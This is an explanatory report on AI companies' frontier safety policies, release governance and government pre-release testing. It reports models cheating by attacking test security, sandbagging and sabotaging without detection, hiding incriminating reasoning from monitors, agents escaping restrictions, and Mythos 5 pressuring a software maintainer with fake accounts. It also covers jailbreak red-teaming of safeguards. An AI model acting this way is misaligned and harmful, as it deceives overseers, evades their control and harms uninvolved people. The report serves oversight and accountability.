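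Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, and it does not quantify acceptable risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, praised the new tracked levels and tighter security but found that Google still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The same is largely true of Microsoft and OpenAI, though both describe more precisely what their decision-makers receive.

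### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic has published its fullest assessments in Risk Reports every three to six months instead of tying them to releases. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released by a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they pose significantly greater risks of misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) or automated research than the models in an earlier report.

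Anthropic chose the longer cycle because it wants a more thorough assessment than it can write for each launch, but this can leave a new model out of the reports for months. For example, if a report published on 15 August covers models released by 20 July and Anthropic releases another model on 1 August, the next report might not appear until mid-February. To limit such gaps, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Smaller improvements can wait for the next report, although Anthropic also publishes system cards, which describe an individual model's tests, risks and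 safeguards.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must go beyond test results and explain how each kind of catastrophe might happen, what evidence it has about its models, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also disclose past changes in its safeguards, missed safety goals, and decisions to use powerful models internally between reports.

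Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as if models recognise tests more often than it believes. This format helps critics challenge a single claim and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

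In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" (SC Media, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*, 2026). It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026), and downgraded a verdict from its February report. The duty to look back therefore revealed a serious failure, but the February report had given readers a more favourable picture than the facts supported.

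Anthropic's thresholds also remain hard to apply. Two weeks before the February rewrite, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. In July it clarified that one part of the threshold is not met if AI tools make research much faster but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, which a steady overall rate would not indicate. But under this rule, models could do a large share of the research before they cross the threshold.

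### Whether other companies' models should count

Withholding a model that helps with cyberattacks may protect nobody if anyone can already download another with the same abilities. This is the argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. Withholding a useful model also deprives users of its benefits, and its developer cannot recall a model that someone else has released. Google applies similar reasoning to security. It sees limited value in closely guarding one model's weights if a comparable model is poorly protected elsewhere.

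Companies account for other available tools at different stages of their reviews. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures its misuse levels against a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore cannot lower a model's rating under those thresholds, though it can affect which safeguards the company considers necessary. Microsoft considers currently available tools, including models with downloadable weights, when it rates a model's capability. In principle, a model that scores high in January could score medium in June if another developer released something similar in between.

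The main objection is that small additions to risk accumulate. If five developers in turn each release a model that raises the chance of a catastrophic attack by 10%, each can call its own contribution modest, but together they raise the chance by about 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so companies can use one another's decisions to justify their own.

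OpenAI restricts when it may relax its safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its protection stronger than the other developer's. These conditions should prevent companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards below one another's. However, they still allow companies to lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

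Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparison with competitors, it must publish what it knows about them, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and trustees must also approve the report.

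Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other companies' models already pose, is useful for deciding where extra safeguards would do the most good. It is a weaker reason to release a dangerous model, because companies rarely know enough about each other's safeguards to compare risks well, and even an accurate comparison leaves nobody responsible for the total risk from all their models.

### The dispute over Anthropic's version 3.0

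The same argument about competitors lies behind Anthropic's most disputed policy change, the February 2026 rewrite that separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, whatever other companies did.

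The gap between Anthropic's new plans and its recommendations for the industry is clearest for models that could replace world-leading weapons specialists. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of these models and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. Its much more demanding recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

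Critics can cite Anthropic's own statement that the old policy pushed it to develop better filters for chemical and biological weapons, because staff had to treat the safeguards as launch requirements. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, and Anthropic gave up its promise before that point. It conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

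Anthropic replies that it could not have kept the old promise on its own. RAND describes the highest of its security levels as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the rewrite, adds that the old promise was never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. GovAI agrees that honesty about these limits is better than a commitment the company would not follow, but notes that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

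The old policy could be revised, but a company that wanted to continue without adequate safeguards would have had to break its rule or rewrite it in public, and either would have drawn attention. Under the new policy, it can continue and explain the gap in a Risk Report. Readers may learn more about the risk, but executives face less pressure to stop.

Anthropic's policy still includes some conditional promises to delay. For example, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate AI research can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay its own models until it does. This could keep careful companies from lowering each other's standards. But the promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors is careless, which is the problem that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy.

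The record since February offers the new approach some support. Anthropic now sets nonbinding public safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after a comparison with results from its paid programmes on biological weapons. The six-week release pause it announced in November is also evidence that it will sometimes hold models back under the looser policy. Neither case is much evidence of what Anthropic would do if it needed a year to make a model safe while competitors kept releasing theirs.

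## Who can approve, delay or stop a release

A promise to hold back a dangerous model means little unless someone has the authority to enforce it. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, specialists assess the risk and more senior people decide whether to release the model. The companies differ most in how they handle objections when those senior people want to launch.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule or stop it | Who learns of it afterwards |
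|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, jointly | Either of the two, by refusing; the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if comparison with competitors plays a major role | The board, the trust and staff; the public, in a redacted version |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Employees who ask for a summary; the public, in published results |
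| Google | Staff who test the model and, where needed, write a safety case; the AGI Futures Council advises | The Launch Review forum | Senior management, by ordinary authority | The public, in documents published with the model |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers | The chief executive and board, by ordinary authority | The board's policy committee, in regular progress reports |

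"Ordinary authority" here means the power any company's leaders have over its products. As far as is publicly known, neither Google nor Microsoft has given anyone outside management separate power to stop a release on safety grounds.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the comments go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, these two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether any model development or deployment that depends on it can go ahead. Both also see the internal criticism, so the drafters cannot keep an objection from them by leaving it out of the report.

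After approving a report, the two executives must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal comments. Neither body normally has to agree first. Directors who object can question the executives or eventually replace them, but the model may already be in use by then.

The exception, noted earlier, is that the board and the trust must both approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The extra check is sensible because an executive who fears losing ground to competitors will be especially tempted to argue that competitors' models are just as dangerous. But the policy has no test for what counts as a major role. Suppose a report argues that Anthropic's filters stop most attacks and adds that a competitor's unprotected model is nearly as capable. Amodei and the officer can approve the report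 alone if the comparison is only background, but they need the board and the trust if the case would fail without it. Amodei and the officer are also likely to be the first to judge which of these applies, although the answer determines whether they can act alone.

Anthropic can release several models between one Risk Report and the next, which creates another gap. One of the officer's six duties is to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. That duty should cover these launches, but the policy does not define which decisions are relevant. The officer also reviews major contracts, which may give them an earlier chance to object, before Anthropic promises a customer something the policy would rule out.

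The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two signatories. If both must approve, either can block a plan by refusing. The policy does not specify who appoints the officer or who can remove him, so it is hard to tell whether he could refuse without risking his position. Jared Kaplan is probably harder to remove than an ordinary employee because he is a co-founder. But he is also the chief science officer, which gives him a stake in the research whose results he has to judge.

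Staff also provide an informal check. Anthropic must share the complete report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff with regular clearance. Until July 2026, this larger group was entitled to the complete report. Anthropic narrowed access because some information is both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive, and because the company is growing. The board also receives quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, including any that turn out to be unfounded. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

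### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust's main power is to elect a majority of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. The trust can therefore strongly influence the company over months or years, but it has only weak influence over a launch planned for next week.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, which Fortune described in October 2026, confirmed the trust's right to elect a majority of the board and barred trustees from directly holding company stock. Because of that right, public shareholders who wanted faster releases could not vote out most of the directors. The right has no end date, though it can be amended. On almost every other question, a single share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. Amodei and Kaplan, the two people who sign off on risk, are both co-founders, so they belong to the group that controls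 most shareholder votes.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust a more direct role in reviewing risk. The trust can now ask for an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also has to brief it regularly. If the trust doesn't request a review, Anthropic must arrange a full outside one only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out of its public version information readers need to judge the conclusions.

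The rules for choosing reviewers are much stricter than those for choosing the Responsible Scaling Officer. A reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there. Anthropic must also avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for companies like itself. Reviewers see almost everything and can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

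Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust consider a report, which would let directors use its findings when they have a vote.

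### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes expert recommendations and the company's leadership decides. However, when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. Without this rule, an executive could avoid the review by declaring that the framework doesn't apply.

The group can seek independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives. OpenAI records its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Colleagues may therefore find out if a leader rejects the group's advice. The framework also asks the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while reducing the risk of severe harm. This discourages needless delay, but it also makes the advisers responsible for protecting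 the schedule.

The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four original members, so he was helping to oversee his own management's decisions. That September, the board gave the committee authority to oversee and review the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models.

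The committee's powers became part of a legal settlement in October 2025, when OpenAI's nonprofit reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Two attorneys general had a say. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and California's supervises charitable assets there. Neither objected to the change, but both obtained commitments first. The main ones appear in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025):

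- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company. It can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees.
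- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and Delaware advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The power to stop a model that has passed its tests matters because a company's safety framework covers only the dangers the company chose to include. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. A model that is alarmingly good at manipulating voters could therefore stay below every threshold in the framework, and the committee could still stop its release.

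It is less clear how the committee uses its authority from day to day. If the committee must approve releases, a model waits until it agrees, but if it can only halt them, a model goes out unless it steps in. California's terms include both powers and describe the approval right as a continuation of existing practice, but do not explain that practice. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, described the committee as having the final say over new models, while OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to leadership. The two descriptions are compatible if leadership decides whether to launch and the committee can refuse, but it is unclear whether the committee votes on every major model or only on those that worry it.

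The settlement makes these powers harder to remove quietly. Anthropic's board can rewrite its policy after consulting the trust, but OpenAI cannot unilaterally end its agreement with California, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Members of the nonprofit's strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. However, OpenAI must give notice of changes to the committee's authority, which implies that it can still make them. The nonprofit also keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board could give up.

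### How independent the committee is

Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much the terms had achieved. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. But it called the result a substantial improvement on that plan, partly because of the power to halt a release. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

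Weissman had a point about the people involved, because at the time of the restructuring the nonprofit and the company had the same directors except for Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but its directors were unlikely to remove themselves. Delaware therefore required at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year.

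On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before that deadline, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the safety committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was becoming a director of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the foundation's announcement he will be only a non-voting observer at the company, so he should count towards Delaware's two. California's terms, however, require one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano's arrival would not be enough.

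Christiano is also a senior adviser at CAISI, the US government centre that tests frontier models. He will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict of interest, but the government also loses the help of one of its most experienced experts on the subject.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify. Someone willing to write this on the day of his appointment seems more likely than most to vote against a launch, but he is one member, and neither state's terms set out how the committee votes.

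OpenAI's Irish subsidiary supplies its most powerful models in the EU, and OpenAI makes the subsidiary's own board responsible for overseeing severe risks for EU purposes. That board and the safety committee both receive important changes to the document that sets out how OpenAI meets its legal duties. OpenAI does not specify in that document whether the Irish board could stop a European launch that the American leadership had approved.

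### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

By 1 September 2026, OpenAI no longer doubted that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. During expert tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to take control of the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

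Some of the delay followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

The evidence for release was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests that tried to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, the case for release also depended on filters, monitoring and limits on access. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and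 Astra in none.

But Astra had also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its visible reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes complete acts of sabotage, without being detected. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety when a model can do this, though OpenAI saw such behaviour mostly when it had told the model to hide.

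OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level. It initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and monitored all external use in which the model operated other software. A conditional release like this is one of the options open to the Safety Advisory Group when it finds that safeguards fall short.

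Neither of OpenAI's two accounts mentions the Safety and Security Committee, and both attribute the decision to "we". The committee may have pressed for the delay, approved the release after a hard argument, or accepted what leadership proposed. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), an English copy of the TechCrunch report, linked Christiano's appointment to renewed scrutiny of OpenAI's safety procedures after agents had repeatedly escaped their restrictions. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on those incidents. OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

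The delay is good evidence that OpenAI will slow down for a serious risk, but not that the committee can force it to. The same applies to GPT-6.1, a later model whose release OpenAI pulled that month over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Executives can withdraw a model themselves, so a withdrawal alone does not show that the committee used its veto. A short public record of each committee decision, even without technical details, would help answer Weissman's criticism.

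### Google and Microsoft keep the decision in management

Google gives a group the power to decide. Its Launch Review forum, at Google DeepMind, approves model releases, while the AGI Futures Council advises. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

A forum with the power to approve releases is harder to ignore than OpenAI's advisory group, because its decisions take effect without an executive's agreement. But its members may have to weigh the danger against the launch date themselves, while OpenAI's advisers can state the risk plainly and leave the commercial choice to someone else. How well the forum works depends heavily on who sits on it and whether they are free to refuse a release.

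Google also reviews applications separately from models. Reviewers can refuse one application, such as an agent for a web browser, and leave the model available for other uses, whereas if the forum refuses a model, every product that needs it has to wait.

At Microsoft, executive officers make the final decision on whether to release a high-risk model. They need the written case for release described earlier and must also be satisfied that staff tested the model seriously, which makes them accountable for the quality of the testing as well as the launch.

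The procedure gives Microsoft's reviewers more influence than the power to make a recommendation usually would. If they conclude that the risk is still high and won't argue otherwise, the officers don't have the written case that the framework requires. To go ahead, the officers would have to find somebody else to write it or break the company's published rules, and either step would leave a record. But this protection depends on reviewers being willing to hold their position against more senior colleagues.

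Microsoft's board is further removed from release decisions and follows the programme through regular progress reports to its policy committee. A director who reads about the programme a few times a year can notice that reviews are short of staff or that incidents are rising, but is unlikely to catch one bad release in time.

### What each design guards against

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on Friday. On Tuesday, testers find a way around its filters that gets useful advice on making a biological weapon in one of every twenty attempts. Fixing the flaw would take a month, and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

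At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would examine the finding and could recommend waiting, or releasing the model only to trusted users until the filters work. This review would keep the company from launching without knowing the danger, and leaders could not easily claim later that they had not known. But the group's advice alone would not stop leaders who understood the danger and still wanted to launch on Friday.

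If the chief executive chooses the advisers, the failure may come earlier and be harder to see. Advisers who owe him their positions, or who have watched him replace a difficult colleague, may describe the flaw as manageable. The records would then show him following expert advice. OpenAI gives employees summaries of the group's recommendations, but this helps only if the summaries include the disagreement.

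Requiring two people to approve a release protects against one person's haste or bad judgement. If each would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The requirement also causes more unnecessary delay. If each would wrongly refuse a safe model 10% of the time, at least one will refuse it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The added delay seems acceptable for a model that might help to kill thousands of people.

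The benefit depends on the two people judging independently. If the second signatory always follows the chief executive, the error rate goes back to 20%. Two founders who have worked together for years, read the same report and fear the same competitor may also make the same mistake in good faith. Anthropic could make deference to the chief executive less likely by giving the board or the trust sole power to appoint and remove the Responsible Scaling Officer. Guarding against shared mistakes calls for somebody from outside, which is a good reason for Anthropic to move its external reviews ahead of the decision.

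A board veto protects against a management team that agrees on the wrong decision. In the example, OpenAI's committee could stop the Friday launch even if every executive supported it, and its members would not be allowed to weigh the competitor's effect on profits. Anthropic would need approval from its board and trust if the argument for launching relied heavily on the competitor's model. Otherwise, the board and trust would normally hear about the decision afterwards.

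Directors can use a veto only if they learn of the problem in time, and they usually depend on management to tell them. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings is meant to reduce that dependence, and he also receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive. But if executives keep a finding from those directors, he won't receive it either. The committee can ask questions under its general authority to review safety practices, but its members would first have to suspect that something was wrong. Requiring testers to report any serious result directly to the committee would remove much of this dependence on management.

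A chief executive who picks the directors can also weaken a veto without changing the rules. He may choose people who are able and honest but inclined to trust him. OpenAI's original committee even included the chief executive himself. Keeping the committee's chair off the company's board is a clear improvement, and so is adding a member who publicly doubts that the company is on a safe path. These protections will last only as long as the people who appoint the committee keep choosing such members.

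## What government institutes test before release

A company's directors and executives learn about its models mostly from its own employees. Government testers can give them a second opinion. The main ones are CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, in the United States and UK AISI in Britain. Both institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers.

### The agreements

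CAISI's first agreements date from August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the institute to access major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies and the institute would also research ways to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

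Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026 that cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

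By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. NIST's wording is unclear about whether the total also includes tests of models already on the market. NIST did not say how many evaluations led a company to change something.

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes, and Microsoft has a separate agreement with each. The AI Security Institute says its work on safeguards is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. Companies have a practical reason to cooperate, since skilled attackers test their systems and report what they find.

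### What the testers receive

Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can learn what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Testing only the finished product would show whether the safeguards worked, but would reveal much less about those capabilities. UK AISI had even deeper access when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, as described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The table shows the main forms of access.

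| What the testers receive | What they can find out |
|---|---|
| The product with its safeguards on | Whether an attacker could succeed against the system customers use |
| A model with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who got past them |
| A system with selected safeguards switched off | How much each layer of protection contributes |
| Prototypes, internal rules and the written reasoning of the company's monitoring models | Where a safeguard fails, and why |

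CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. This lets officials compare a model's answers about weapons with secret information that most company employees cannot see. But the company may learn that its model is dangerous without learning exactly which answers were the problem.

Companies also take a risk when they hand over sensitive details. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that concentrating model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also said companies that took part in a newer federal review would likely face more probing questions about how they had built and trained their models.

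NIST's announcements set no minimum time for testing. The newer review has a time limit, but only for models with advanced cyber capabilities. President Trump created the review in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

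The order sets a maximum of 30 days, so a company that offered three would still comply. Even the full 30 days can leave little time for fixes. Suppose a company provides a model on 1 March and plans to share it with partners on 31 March. If testers find a serious flaw on 26 March, the company has five days to fix it, and the testers have almost no time to check the fix.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

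ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a computer for its user, including on websites where the user has logged in. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so that CAISI could learn how the system worked. CAISI later tested the released product and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

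CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI had other protections, but after further analysis it demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. The team reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The quick repair is good evidence that government testers should have direct contact with a company's engineers. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, since CAISI found the flaws in a product that people were already using. The team's first conclusion was also too optimistic, and the team might have reported the two flaws as harmless if its access had ended a few days earlier.

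### A summer of work on biological safeguards

UK AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI's testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to earlier results.

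The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get past the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain its filters. OpenAI also fixed configuration errors that had let malicious material through without triggering a check.

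According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The testers had advantages an attacker would lack, including inside knowledge of the safeguards and an exemption from account bans. Their successes therefore overstate how easily an outsider could get past the safeguards, but the extra access suited a project meant to find and fix as many weaknesses as possible.

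Most of the detail about both projects comes from OpenAI, which had more reason to publicise successful repairs than findings it had rejected. A statement by NIST does not independently confirm OpenAI's account, because NIST is CAISI's parent agency and refers readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for a description of the improvements.

### The July 2026 incident

A later case began with a failure in UK AISI's own cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, when models took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

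UK AISI published an incident report and improved the isolation and monitoring of its test systems. It then investigated why the model had ignored the limits it was given, and Anthropic did a separate analysis. The evaluation of hacking skill had produced important evidence about the model's alignment, but it had also exposed outsiders to some of the danger UK AISI was trying to measure. An institute that tests powerful models needs containment that works even when a model misbehaves, and UK AISI's had not been good enough.

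### What a company must do with a finding

The public evidence suggests that the agreements require very little. NIST described the institute's feedback in 2024 as covering "potential safety improvements", and in 2026 it described the improvements companies make as voluntary. Neither announcement mentions a duty to fix a flaw, delay a launch, publish the result or show it to the board.

The next step therefore depends on the company's own procedures. In the ChatGPT Agent case, OpenAI could solve the problem by repairing the product. But if testing found that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, engineers might not be able to remove the danger quickly, and the finding would need to reach the people who decide on the release. At OpenAI it could go to the Safety Advisory Group, and at Microsoft it could form part of the evidence sent to executive officers.

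A company could make government findings harder to overlook by promising in its safety framework to send them, unedited, to everyone with authority over the release. OpenAI's safety committee would benefit most from this because it otherwise relies largely on management for information.

Neither institute has a general power to block a model. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The June executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

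### What the tests can miss

CAISI focuses on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and the executive order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model could do well on all these tests and still give poor medical advice or encourage a lonely user to depend on it. The company's own reviewers are still mainly responsible for those problems.

Finding no failures in these areas is also limited evidence of safety. A safeguard that fails once in every hundred attempts has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 300 independent attempts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If users then made a million similar attempts, it would fail about 10,000 times. Skilled testers do better than random sampling because they learn from each attempt, but this takes time.

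Voluntary testing also leaves gaps when companies don't take part. The Congressional Research Service noted that NIST's original agreements did not include every frontier developer and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. It warned that the new review could be inadequate if major developers declined to participate, if it defined covered models too narrowly, or if it was too brief to identify the risks.

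The results may become even harder for outsiders to see. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June 2026 that CAISI would probably continue its evaluations but might not be able to make its findings public. Some officials thought the executive order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group.

The White House settled the details of the new cyber tests in August but did not immediately explain how it would report the results (Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). It then told a few technology firms that it would not publish the framework for the reviews. People in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed might stay out of a process they knew little about (Semafor (2026), *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News (2026), *White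 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

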